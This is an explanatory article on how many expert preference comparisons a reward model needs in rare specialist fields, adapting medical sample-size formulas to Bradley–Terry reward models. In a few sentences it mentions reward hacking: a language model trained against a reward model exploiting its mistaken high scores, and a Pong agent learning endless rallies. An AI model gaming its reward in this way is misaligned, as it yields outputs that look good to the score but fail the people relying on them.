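# How much expert feedback reliable reward models need in rare specialist domains

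## What is a reward model, and why are a few hundred expert judgments a problem?

A reward model is a model trained on human judgments to score the outputs of an AI system. Given a prompt and one response, it produces a single number, which should be higher the better people would like the response. Developers use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or sound medical advice, but most people can pick the better of two attempts. Each such pick is called a comparison. Comparisons remain the usual training data, partly because people find it hard to give consistent absolute scores, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019).

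Developers normally build a reward model by replacing the last layer of a language model with one that produces a number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a simple version, in which the language model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called features, and the new layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

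Developers use the score in three ways. The best known is to train a language model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people compare summaries of Reddit posts and fitted a reward model to their choices. They then used reinforcement learning, a kind of automated trial and error, to adjust a language model so that its summaries earned higher scores. In 61% of comparisons, people preferred these summaries to the ones the posts' writers had supplied, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human examples. The second use, best-of-N sampling, requires no further training of the language model. The model produces N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The third use is monitoring, where a low score blocks an output or sends it to a human.

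For everyday chat, people who can compare two answers are easy to find. In a rare specialist field, a few hundred comparisons may be all anyone can get, and whether that is enough depends a good deal on which of these uses the developer plans.

### From scores to probabilities

Almost all reward models of this kind rest on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how scores relate to choices. If d is the score of response A minus the score of response B, then

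P(expert prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Suppose two answers to a question about drug dosing score 2.5 (A) and 1.5 (B). The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that an expert will prefer A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Scores of 102.5 and 101.5 would give the same 73%, because the formula depends only on the gap. A single score therefore can't be read as a probability, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that using one as a safety gate requires an extra step to convert it to a probability. This makes monitoring more demanding than picking the best of N answers.

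Training finds the weights that minimize the log loss. For one comparison, the log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the expert's choice. In the dosing example, the loss is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31, if the expert picks A, and −ln(0.27), or about 1.31, if the expert picks B. A model that has learned nothing and gives each option a 50% probability has a loss of about 0.69 on every comparison.

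| Score gap (A minus B) | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the expert picks A | Loss if the expert picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 4.018 |

The values in the last column have no upper limit, so one confident mistake can outweigh many correct predictions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which brought the method into deep learning, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) reduced this risk by assuming that a human answers at random 10% of the time. This keeps any predicted preference below 95%.

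### Wrong ranking and false confidence

A reward model can rank a worse answer above a better one, or rank them correctly but get the size of the gap badly wrong. The usual measure of ranking is accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. The measure of confidence is calibration. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) defines it as agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur. If a calibrated model gives the favoured answer a 73% chance of being preferred in each of many pairs, experts should prefer that answer in about 73% of them.

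Suppose experts prefer A in 73% of pairs like the dosing one. A model with a gap of 1 has an average loss of 0.58 on such pairs. A model with a gap of 4 has the same accuracy but an average loss of 1.09, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each answer a 50% chance.

How much this matters depends on how the reward model is used. It doesn't affect best-of-N, because the same response wins if every score is multiplied by four. A monitor with a fixed probability threshold will approve answers that it should have sent to a human. The effect on training is somewhere in between. The standard method, as Liu, Shi and Sun describe it, maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, so multiplying all the scores by four has the same effect as cutting the penalty to a quarter.

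In practice, a reward model can become less accurate but better calibrated. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets, so that the rejected response counted as the winner. The reward models trained on the altered data kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, but their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, the calibration error (the average distance between predicted and observed frequencies) fell from 0.183 to 0.086, which suggests that the model trained on the original labels was overconfident.

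Thies and colleagues found that among published reward models, the well-calibrated ones also tend to be accurate, though a model can still do well on one measure and poorly on the other. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that report their own uncertainty, separately counts the cases where a model is confident but wrong. That count is probably the most important one in a specialist domain, because there may be no second expert to catch the error.

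### How overfitting creates false confidence

Small datasets produce false confidence through overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the training data. Suppose specialists prefer an answer that cites a guideline over one that doesn't 70% of the time. A developer collects ten comparisons, and by luck the expert picks the citing answer in nine of them (the chance of nine or more is about 15%). The model has one weight to fit, and the best-fitting value is ln(9/1), or 2.2, which corresponds to a 90% preference. The true value is ln(7/3), or 0.85. The model's log loss is a low 0.33 on the training data but averages 0.76 on new comparisons. That is worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50% every time, even though the model has correctly learned that specialists tend to prefer the citing answer.

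With one weight, luck could just as easily have made the model too timid, but the effects of luck stop cancelling out when there are many weights, because fitting gives large weights to whichever features happened to line up with the verdicts. If 768 features have nothing to do with quality and each picks an answer by coin toss, the chance that a given feature agrees with all ten verdicts, or disagrees with all ten, is 2 in 1,024. On average, one or two of the 768 will do so by accident, and the fit will give them large weights.

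The figure of 768 is at the low end for real systems. Liu, Shi and Sun list feature counts from 768 for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3, with 4,096 common among models of around seven billion parameters. Once features outnumber comparisons, some set of weights will nearly always reproduce every verdict in the training set, even if the verdicts were decided by coin toss. Making those weights larger then pushes the training loss towards zero and the predictions towards 0% and 100%. A model that fits 4,096 weights freely to three hundred comparisons has more than 13 weights for each comparison.

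Practitioners mostly limit overfitting by stopping training early. Ziegler and colleagues went through their human data only once for this reason. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practical handbook, gives the same advice and treats validation accuracy above about 75% as a likely sign that the model has learned the annotators' quirks. That rule of thumb is for datasets of 100,000 comparisons or more, and it gives little guidance to someone with 300.

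### What makes a domain rare

A domain is rare here if it has few qualified experts, few cases, or both. If only a few dozen scholars can read an ancient language but its texts are plentiful, every judgment can cover a new case, and the limit is the scholars' time. If many surgeons could assess a complication that hospitals see only a few times a year, recruiting more surgeons mostly adds opinions about the same few cases. Developers can invent more cases, but someone has to confirm that they are realistic, usually an expert whose time is already scarce.

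Even large collections of expert judgments can include few from a given specialty. In HealthBench, physicians grade AI answers to health questions against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) breaks down the benchmark's 29,511 graded cases by specialty and counts 6,011 in family medicine and 44 in vascular surgery. Each case is one answer judged on one criterion, not a patient, and the counts are rough because a language model assigned the specialties. At a median of two physicians per case, the 44 cases amount to perhaps 90 individual verdicts. It is also unclear whether vascular surgeons gave those verdicts, because the dataset identifies physicians only by anonymous codes, and Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person had graded.

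### How large preference datasets usually are

Ninety judgments is very few by the field's standards, and so is nine hundred. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 human judgments to teach a model a writing style and 60,000 to teach it to summarise. In each judgment, a person chose the best of four texts. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of summaries. Shen and colleagues report that the reward model for WebGPT, an early system that answered questions by browsing the web, learned from 16,000 comparisons, and that Llama 2's used 2.9 million and was still improving. The three open datasets in the *RewardUQ* experiments contain roughly 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons.

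*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open reward models at the far end of the range, trained on 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. Only about a million of these came from the stage that involved human annotators, and even there many of the labels came from LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade or compare outputs. The rest passed through automatic filters. The paper's experiments suggest that the human input accounted for much of the improvement. In a test on one round of data, filtering by LLM judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by humans raised it by 2.3.

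Developers rely on machines partly because human comparisons are expensive. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* puts a smaller contract for them at around $500,000 and reports that many new teams skip human data. With specialists, time is likely to run out before money does. If an expert needs ten minutes to read and weigh two long technical answers, 300 comparisons take 50 hours, which a willing colleague might agree to. Matching the 60,000 judgments of the early summarisation work would take 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time reading.

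Common practice in the field doesn't prove that a few hundred judgments are too few. Christiano and colleagues taught simulated robots to move with 700 human comparisons per task, and taught one to do backflips with 900, in less than an hour of human time. But small numbers were easier to work with in their setting, because the judges watched clips of one or two seconds and needed no expertise, the quality they judged was simple, and new comparisons kept arriving as the robot's behaviour changed. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, results got much worse. In the video game Pong, for example, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

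Adding data does not always help much. Ziegler and colleagues found no clear gain from using 20,000 judgments instead of 5,000 on their style tasks. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a roughly log-linear trend, in which each doubling of the dataset adds about the same amount of accuracy, so each early comparison adds far more than each later one. Shen and colleagues noted that there was "no consensus" on how large a preference dataset should be, and found that training on 10,000 comparisons from one dataset gave better results on a standard benchmark than training on 140,000 from another.

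Hardly any of this evidence comes from training sets of only a few hundred varied expert comparisons. The smallest training set in the main experiment of *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) has 600 comparisons, but they cover only two prompts, and the judgments came from a large reward model instead of humans.

### Clinical prediction models

Medical statisticians have worked at this scale for decades. A clinical prediction model is an equation that estimates a patient's risk of some outcome from several measured predictors, such as age, blood pressure and test results. QRISK, for example, estimates the risk of heart disease and stroke. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020) write in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* that researchers publish hundreds of these models every year, many of them built on too few patients, and that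 the resulting errors lead to wrong decisions about some people's care. They describe overfitting of the same kind as in the guideline example above, where predictions for new patients are too close to 1 for people at above-average risk and too close to 0 for people at below-average risk.

Clinical prediction models and reward models both predict a binary outcome, since a patient either has a heart attack or doesn't, and an expert picks answer A or B. Data are expensive in both fields, and confident errors do harm, as when a doctor sends home a patient whose risk looked negligible or a monitor passes a dangerous answer. The mathematics is also nearly identical. Liu, Shi and Sun show that when the score is a weighted sum of features, fitting a Bradley–Terry model is the same as running logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Logistic regression is the standard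 tool for clinical models with a yes-or-no outcome. Even so, nobody seems to have published work that fully applies the medical sample-size methods to reward models.

Nobody trains a system to exploit a medical risk score such as QRISK, and the next thousand patients will resemble the last thousand fairly well. Reinforcement learning against a reward model, by contrast, changes the outputs that the model has to score. It favours whatever scores highly, including answers that score highly by mistake. Liu, Shi and Sun warn that the language model may "exploit weaknesses of the reward model" instead of improving. Best-of-N sampling also favours mistaken high scores, though less strongly, because it picks the top-scoring answer from a batch. The medical methods aim at reliable predictions for new cases from the same population, so they carry over best to a reward model that monitors an unchanging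 system and least well to one that developers use for training.

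## How do medical statisticians work out a minimum sample size?

For years, many researchers who built clinical prediction models followed a rule of thumb that called for at least ten events per candidate parameter. An event is a patient who has the outcome, such as a heart attack. A candidate parameter is any coefficient the researchers consider while building the model, whether or not they keep it. A team that wants to try 12 coefficients therefore needs at least 120 patients who have heart attacks, which means following about 1,200 patients if one in ten has a heart attack. Researchers count events because data on a thousand patients provide little information about who is at risk if only three of them have heart attacks. If most patients have the outcome, researchers instead count the smaller group without it.

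### The ten-events rule

The rule goes back to simulation studies that Peduzzi, Concato and their collaborators published in 1995 and 1996. In a simulation study, statisticians invent a population with known coefficients, draw many artificial datasets from it, and check how well the fitted models estimate those coefficients. Riley and colleagues note in their 2020 guide that these studies dealt more with the bias and precision of single coefficients than with the accuracy of the predicted risks. A single coefficient is useful to a researcher who wants to know how much smoking adds to someone's risk. But a doctor who uses a prediction model needs an accurate probability from the whole equation, and coefficients that each look acceptable can still combine to produce predictions that are too extreme.

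The evidence for the number ten was also weak. Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016) re-examined three earlier simulation studies in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* and found that only one supported it. Their own simulations showed that the problems with small datasets also depend on other factors, including the total number of patients. Ogundimu, Altman and Collins (2016) drew repeated samples from more than two million general-practice records in *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models* and also concluded that events per variable alone cannot determine an adequate sample size. Other statisticians had proposed minimums of 15, 20 or even 50, while some thought that fewer than ten could be enough. Riley and colleagues, who had used the rule to justify their own studies, took this disagreement to mean that the right ratio varies between settings.

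### Four criteria

*Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2019) proposed three criteria for models of yes-or-no outcomes, and the 2020 guide added a fourth. Researchers calculate the minimum sample size for each criterion and use the largest.

The first criterion is that the data should pin down the overall risk, meaning the proportion of patients who have the outcome. If that proportion is φ, the number of patients needed to estimate it to within five percentage points (with 95% confidence) is

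n = (1.96 / 0.05)² × φ(1 − φ)

This comes to 385 patients if half of them have the outcome, 246 if a fifth do and 139 if a tenth do. The number of predictors doesn't appear in the formula, so even the simplest model needs at least this many patients.

The second criterion limits the average error in individual predictions. If a patient's true risk is 20% and the model predicts 26%, the error is six points. From simulations across many scenarios, van Smeden and other statisticians fitted a formula for the number of patients at which the average error, m, should be acceptably small:

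n = exp((−0.508 + 0.259 ln φ + 0.504 ln p − ln m) / 0.544)

Here p is the number of candidate parameters. With ten parameters, an outcome that occurs in 30% of patients and a target average error of 0.05, the formula gives a minimum sample of 461 patients. Halving the error to 0.025 multiplies the sample by about 3.6. Riley and colleagues restrict the formula to models with no more than 30 candidate predictors. The usual target of 0.05 is loose for a rare outcome, because an error of five percentage points is large when the average risk is only 5%. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of sample size requirements for developing risk prediction models*, argue that the target should depend on how common the outcome is. In their own tests, they set it at a tenth of the outcome's frequency.

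The other two criteria limit overfitting, and both use the same formula. The first is that the fitted coefficients should need to shrink by no more than 10%. The second is that the model should not appear to fit its training data much better than it will fit new patients.

### Deriving the shrinkage formula

Researchers multiply a model's coefficients by the shrinkage factor, S, to correct for overfitting. An S of 1 means no correction is needed. Riley and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts death within a year among diabetic patients starting dialysis. Its developers fitted it to 394 patients, 84 of whom had died, and estimated a shrinkage factor of 0.903. Multiplying by 0.903 reduced the coefficient for smoking from 0.631 to 0.570.

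In that example the developers estimated S after fitting the model. To plan a study, researchers need to predict S before they have any data. The starting point is the likelihood-ratio statistic, LR, which measures how much the predictors improve the fit. It is twice the difference between two totals:

LR = 2 × (total log loss without predictors − total log loss with them)

"Without predictors" means that the model gives every patient the average risk. Even predictors that have nothing to do with the outcome reduce the log loss on the training data a little by chance. In a large sample, each useless parameter adds about 1 to LR on average. A model with p parameters therefore gets roughly p of its LR from luck, and p/LR is the share of the apparent improvement that luck accounts for. In 1990 Van Houwelingen and Le Cessie proposed the remaining share as an estimate of the shrinkage factor:

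S = 1 − p/LR

For S to be 0.9, luck can account for only a tenth of the improvement, so LR must be ten times p. A model with 20 candidate parameters needs an LR of 200.

LR grows with the number of patients, so the next step is to express it per patient. The Cox–Snell R² does this. It is a measure of how much of the outcome a model explains, and its value on the training data, written here as R₀², is

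R₀² = 1 − exp(−LR/n)

Rearranging gives

LR = −n ln(1 − R₀²)

and putting this into the formula for S gives

S = 1 + p / (n ln(1 − R₀²))

The minus sign has become a plus because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative.

Overfitting inflates R₀², so it is the wrong number to plan with. The value to expect in new patients, R², is approximately S × R₀². Replacing R₀² with R²/S gives

S = 1 + p / (n ln(1 − R²/S))

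and solving for n gives the sample size:

n = p / ((S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S))

In Riley and colleagues' example, a team has 20 candidate parameters, expects an R² of 0.1 and wants a shrinkage factor (S) of 0.9. R²/S is then 0.111, and ln(1 − 0.111) is −0.1178. Multiplying this by S − 1, which is −0.1, gives 0.01178, and dividing 20 by 0.01178 gives 1,698 patients. Each patient adds about 0.118 to LR, so it takes 1,698 of them to reach 200.

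The minimum sample size is proportional to p, so halving the number of candidate parameters halves the number of patients needed. It also rises sharply as R² falls, because a weaker signal takes more patients to distinguish from chance. In the same example, an R² of 0.05 raises the minimum to about 3,500, and an R² of 0.2 lowers it to 796.

The choice of 0.9 is a judgment based on earlier advice from the statistician Frank Harrell, a co-author of the 2019 paper. He had suggested that a shrinkage factor below about 0.9 should make researchers worry about predictions for new patients. A stricter target quickly increases the minimum sample size. In the first part of the 2019 work, which covers outcomes measured on a continuous scale, Riley and colleagues found that raising the target from 0.90 to 0.95 increased the minimum in one example from 169 people to 361.

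The fourth criterion can also push the target above 0.9. For yes-or-no outcomes, the Cox–Snell R² has a ceiling below 1: 0.75 if half of patients have the outcome, 0.33 if 5% do and 0.11 if 1% do. Dividing R² by its ceiling gives Nagelkerke's R², which runs from 0 to 1. Riley and colleagues want its value on the training data to exceed its expected value in new patients by no more than 0.05, which requires

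S ≥ R² / (R² + 0.05 × ceiling)

If the result is above 0.9, researchers use it in the sample-size formula instead of 0.9. This happens mainly with models that predict well. For an outcome in 5% of patients, an expected R² of 0.1 gives 0.858, so they keep 0.9, while an R² of 0.2 gives 0.924, which they use instead.

Few researchers need to do these calculations by hand. Riley and colleagues wrote pmsampsize, a package for the statistics programs Stata and R that covers every criterion except the one on average error. For a yes-or-no outcome, the user enters the number of candidate parameters, the expected proportion of patients with the outcome, and the expected R².

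### Why no single ratio works

In the worked example, the formula gives 1,698 patients whether 10% or 30% of them have the outcome. At 10%, there are 170 events, or 8.5 per parameter. At 30%, there are 509, or 25.5 per parameter. Anyone who plans for a fixed number of events per parameter will therefore get the sample size wrong in at least one of these cases.

Riley and colleagues also apply the criteria to three medical problems: diagnosing Chagas disease, a parasitic infection; predicting pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy; and predicting whether venous thromboembolism, a blood clot in a vein, will recur after treatment. In each case, they imagine a team adding new predictors to an existing model.

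| Model | Candidate parameters | Expected R² | Minimum patients | Events per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chagas disease | 24 | 0.288 | 668 | 4.8 |
| Pre-eclampsia | 30 | 0.05 | 5,249 | 8.75 |
| Recurrent blood clots | 25 | 0.051 | 4,286 | 23 |

The Chagas model needs far fewer patients because its predictors are much more informative. The shrinkage criterion alone requires 623 patients, and the fourth criterion raises this to 668. The other two models have almost the same R² and need almost the same number of patients per parameter, about 175 and 171. Their events per parameter differ because only 5% of the women develop pre-eclampsia, while about 13% of the clot patients have a recurrence.

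Under the old rule of ten events per parameter, the clot model would have an expected shrinkage factor of 0.79, which means its coefficients could be about a quarter too large.

If a team can recruit only 2,000 clot patients, Riley and colleagues recommend cutting the list of candidate predictors, in this case to 12 parameters. They advise against accepting a lower S or assuming a higher R² instead. The cut has to be based on earlier studies, or on methods that group similar predictors without using the outcome. Choosing the predictors that look best in the new data would reintroduce the overfitting that the cut is meant to limit.

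### Why every candidate counts

Researchers often test a long list of predictors on their data and build the final model from the few that did best. Setting p to the number of predictors kept underestimates how much of the final model's LR is due to chance. Suppose a team tests 23 predictors that have nothing to do with the outcome. Each adds about 1 to LR by chance, for a total of about 23. If the team keeps the best five, those five account for about 15 of the 23 on average, so a calculation with p = 5 misses about two-thirds of what they add by chance.

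A model can also have more parameters than predictors. Tumour grade with three categories takes two parameters, and a curved relationship between age and risk takes at least two. An interaction, where the effect of one predictor depends on another, adds more.

Two studies from 2026 show how much the minimum sample size depends on how predictors are counted. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Peripheral blood T-lymphocyte subsets provide prediction of early postoperative recurrence*, built a model to predict whether lung cancer would return within two years of surgery. They had 670 patients, 136 recurrences and 23 candidate predictors, or 5.9 recurrences per predictor. Two automatic selection methods reduced the predictors to five. They then recalculated the ratio as 27.2 and used p = 5 in the formula, with an R² of 0.15, to get a minimum of 275 patients. With p = 23, the same formula gives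 1,262, nearly twice as many patients as they had. Even 23 is probably an undercount, because tumour site alone has five categories.

*Preoperative Inflammatory Markers and Sonographic Free Peritoneal Fluid* (Tchouala Tchakoute, Roșca and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that estimates whether a child's appendix has burst, using data from 142 children, 27 of whom had a burst appendix. The researchers chose two of its three predictors in advance and picked the third from four ultrasound signs because it was the one associated with the outcome. They therefore reported 4.5 events (burst appendices) per parameter, counting all six candidates, as well as the higher figure of 9.0 for the final three. To see how much this choice had inflated the results, they repeated it in 1,000 resampled versions of the data. It made little difference, since the same sign was selected 94.6% of the time.

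When Tchouala Tchakoute and colleagues applied the sample-size formulas, however, they went back to three parameters. This gave minimums of 71 patients for shrinkage and 79 for optimism in model fit, both well below the 142 they had. With six parameters, the minimums are 141 and 158, so their sample only just meets the first and falls short of the second. It also falls short of the 237 patients required by the overall-risk criterion, as the researchers acknowledge. That minimum is the same however many predictors there are.

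### How often researchers ignore sample size

Most published models in the best available survey were built on too few patients. Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, reviewed 119 studies from July 2020 that had built a logistic regression model for a medical outcome. Only nine justified their sample size. The reviewers could calculate a minimum for 94, and 69 of these (73%) fell short of it. The median minimum was 971 patients. About a quarter of the 94 had too few patients even to estimate the overall risk properly, a requirement that doesn't depend on the number of predictors.

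The true shortfall may well be larger. For 21 of the studies, the reviewers had to use performance on the training data, which overfitting inflates, so the calculated minimum is too low. The 2020 guide was only four months old at the time, so the survey can't show whether researchers adopted the new methods later. The new formulas were not the only standard the studies missed, since 63 of 95 also failed the old ten-events rule (the abstract gives a higher figure, 75%).

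Recent papers suggest that adoption has been patchy. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss* (2026) planned for ten patients per candidate variable, although the old rule requires ten events. The study ended up with 115 patients but only 18 events for a model with six predictors, or three events per predictor, and the paper describes the mistake.

Calculations done with software can also be wrong. *Nutritional risk and cancer pain as determinants of radiotherapy-induced severe lymphocytopenia* (2026), a study of 97 patients, reports a minimum of 119 from pmsampsize, based on the three predictors in the final model, an R² of 0.10 and an outcome in 42.3% of patients. Those inputs should give 255 patients to meet the shrinkage criterion and 376 to estimate the overall risk.

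### The problem of guessing R²

The shrinkage formula requires R², which nobody knows until they have built the model. Riley and colleagues recommend taking it from an earlier model for a similar population and outcome. If the earlier paper doesn't report R², researchers can often estimate it from the c-statistic, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. A c-statistic of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. For the blood-clot model, the c-statistic of 0.69 gave an estimated R² of 0.052, compared with the 0.056 that the model's developers supplied.

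Without an earlier model, the guess is much cruder. Riley and colleagues suggest assuming that R² will be 15% of its ceiling. If the predictors measure the underlying process directly, as organ function does for the short-term risk of death in intensive care, they suggest 50%. The difference between these defaults is large. *Development and validation of a machine-learning model* (2024), a study of death among sepsis patients with kidney injury, used the 50% figure with 42 candidate parameters and reports a minimum of 932 patients for the shrinkage criterion. With 15%, the answer is about 3,650. The study's calculation drew on data from 4,001 patients, so it passes either way, but a smaller study could pass or fail on this assumption alone. (The largest minimum the researchers found was 1,507, for average error, from a formula that Riley and colleagues recommend for no more than 30 predictors.)

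Guessing too high a value for R² leads to overfitting. Suppose a team plans for an R² of 0.1 and recruits the 1,698 patients from the worked example, but the true value is 0.05. The formula then gives a shrinkage factor of about 0.81 instead of 0.9. Riley and colleagues therefore advise choosing a low value when in doubt. A specialist field with no earlier models has little other guidance for choosing one.

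### Testing the formula

Even with the right R², the formula can give the wrong sample size, because 1 − p/LR is only an approximation. To test the formula, Pavlou and colleagues simulated populations with different outcome frequencies and c-statistics, drew 2,000 datasets of the recommended size from each, fitted a model to every dataset and tested it on 100,000 new cases. They measured overfitting by the calibration slope, which describes how well the spread of a model's predictions matches reality in new data and is below 1 when the predictions are too extreme. An accurate formula would have produced an average slope of 0.9.

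It was close to 0.9 for models of modest strength, but fell to 0.82 or lower when the c-statistic was 0.9. Reaching 0.9 required a sample at least 20% larger for a c-statistic of 0.8, 50% larger for 0.85 and 100% larger for 0.9. The formula therefore underestimates the sample needed for the models that predict best, and it also gives its smallest samples for those models.

For example, the shrinkage formula gave a sample size of about 620 patients for the Chagas model. At that size, Pavlou and colleagues found an average slope of 0.80 and a 52% chance that a given dataset would produce a model with a slope below 0.8. Reaching an average of 0.9 took 1,310 patients, or about 9.5 events per parameter instead of 4.8. That is almost what the old rule would have given, but it is still well under half the figure for the clot model, so a single ratio would not suit both models.

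Pate, Martin and Riley (2026) tested Riley's formula in *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression*, using simulations of thousands of randomly generated scenarios. They confirmed that the formula gives samples that are too small for strong models, and found that it gives samples larger than necessary for weak ones, with the changeover at a c-statistic of about 0.7. In 95% of their scenarios, the average slope at the recommended sample size was between 0.81 and 0.99. When they chose the sample size by simulation, as Pavlou and colleagues propose, the range was 0.88 to 0.92. They now consider simulation often preferable to the formula. It takes about a minute in Pavlou and colleagues' free software, though the user still has to guess how strong the model will be.

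### Averages and single datasets

The other main objection is that all these targets are averages, which a better formula would not change. Across many datasets of the recommended size, the shrinkage factor would average 0.9, but a team has only one dataset, and its factor may be lower. Pavlou and colleagues found that even when they set the sample size correctly by simulation, about 12% of models had a calibration slope below 0.8. Shrinking the coefficients afterwards does not reliably fix this, because a small dataset also gives a poor estimate of how much to shrink them.

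The criteria don't guarantee that any particular coefficient is accurate, either. In the clot example, Riley and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting the effect of age would take 4,718 patients, while the model as a whole needs 4,286. A predictor that applies to only a few patients could require many more.

The risk of an unlucky dataset is greatest for models with few predictors. Pavlou and colleagues varied the number of predictors while keeping the average slope close to 0.9. The slope fell below 0.8 in 8% of models with 22 predictors and 21% of models with four. A model with four predictors needs far fewer patients to reach the target, and chance has more influence on a small dataset. Cutting the number of candidate predictors therefore makes a small sample acceptable on average but leaves a substantial chance of a bad model. Pavlou and colleagues recommend choosing a target strict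 enough to keep that chance low, and a general simulation framework from 2025 lets researchers plan for it directly.

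## How many parameters can a few hundred comparisons support?

The medical formula requires a count of candidate parameters, a target for shrinkage and a guess at R². A developer can supply all three for a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features. Under moderate assumptions, 500 comparisons support about ten weights. The sample-size figures for reward models below are new calculations from published formulas, and nobody has tested them on real expert comparisons.

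### From comparisons to logistic regression

Suppose a developer scores answers about drug dosing on three features: whether the answer cites a guideline (1 or 0), how many contraindications it names, and its length in hundreds of words. Answer A has the values 1, 3 and 4, and answer B has 0, 1 and 2. Each score is a weighted sum, so the gap between the scores is the same weighted sum of the differences, which are 1, 2 and 2. With weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.2, the gap is

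0.8 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1

and the Bradley–Terry model predicts a 73% chance that the expert prefers A. To fit the weights, the developer enters each comparison as one row of data, with the three differences as predictors and the expert's choice as the outcome, and runs an ordinary logistic regression. The idea is old. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace it to a 1973 paper by Springall.

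The original Bradley–Terry model has no features and gives every competitor its own score. That works for chatbot leaderboards. In one that Sun and colleagues describe, 130 language models took part in 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 each. In reward modelling, an answer usually appears in only one comparison, so 300 comparisons involve 600 answers. Fitting a separate score to each of them would give no way to score a new answer, whereas weights on features can be applied to any answer.

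This regression has no intercept. In a clinical model, the intercept sets the risk for a patient whose predictors are all zero. Here, all zeros means that the two answers are identical on every feature, so the prediction has to be 50%. Anything the two answers share also cancels out, so properties of the question, such as its difficulty, can't affect the prediction by themselves. They matter only through interactions (perhaps citing a guideline counts for more in questions about rare diseases), and each interaction is another candidate parameter.

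### Which medical criteria carry over

The overall-risk criterion, which requires 385 patients when half of them have the outcome, does not apply if a coin toss decides which answer is A. A then wins half the time by design, so there is no overall rate to estimate. Experts may still favour whichever answer they read first. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes extensions that use an extra term to handle a similar problem, home advantage in sport. A term for reading order would add one parameter, which the developer can leave out when scoring new answers.

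The criterion applies again when experts give pass/fail judgments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that comparisons provide information only about score gaps. However many the developer collects, they can't establish whether 5% or 50% of answers are unacceptable. A monitor with a threshold for safe answers requires that information, so experts must grade single answers and the model needs an intercept. If a tenth of answers fail, the usual margin of five percentage points requires 139 judgments, but the estimated range still runs from 5% to 15%. Narrowing the margin to two points requires 865 judgments.

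Limiting the average error in predicted probabilities still makes sense for comparisons. With a 50% outcome rate, ten parameters and an average error of five percentage points, the formula gives 588 comparisons. This probably overstates the number needed a little, because the formula comes from simulations of ordinary clinical models with an intercept. A developer who only wants to pick the best of N answers can ignore this criterion.

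The two criteria on overfitting apply unchanged to comparisons, but the optimism criterion rarely matters. The maximum possible R² for comparisons is 0.75, and with that maximum the optimism criterion raises the shrinkage target above 0.9 only if R² exceeds about 0.34. So the developer usually needs only the shrinkage formula, which requires an estimate of R².

### From log loss to sample size

Developers seldom report the Cox–Snell R² of a reward model, but they can calculate it from the log loss. Without features, the average loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If the average loss with features is L, the likelihood-ratio statistic is

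LR = 2n(ln 2 − L)

and putting this into the definition of R² gives

R² = 1 − exp(−2(ln 2 − L))

L should be measured on comparisons outside the training data. Riley and colleagues note that an R² measured on new cases needs no correction for overfitting. If L is 0.60, R² is 0.170, and the medical formula gives 478 comparisons for ten parameters and a shrinkage target of 0.9.

| Log loss on new comparisons | R² | Comparisons needed for 10 parameters | Parameters that 300 comparisons support | Parameters that 500 comparisons support |
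|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.249 | 309 | 9 | 16 |
| 0.60 | 0.170 | 478 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.65 | 0.083 | 1,038 | 2 | 4 |

A calibrated model with a loss of 0.55 can be right on at most 76% of comparisons. The limit is 71% at a loss of 0.60 and 65% at 0.65. The model needs about 31 comparisons per parameter at a loss of 0.55 and about 104 at 0.65.

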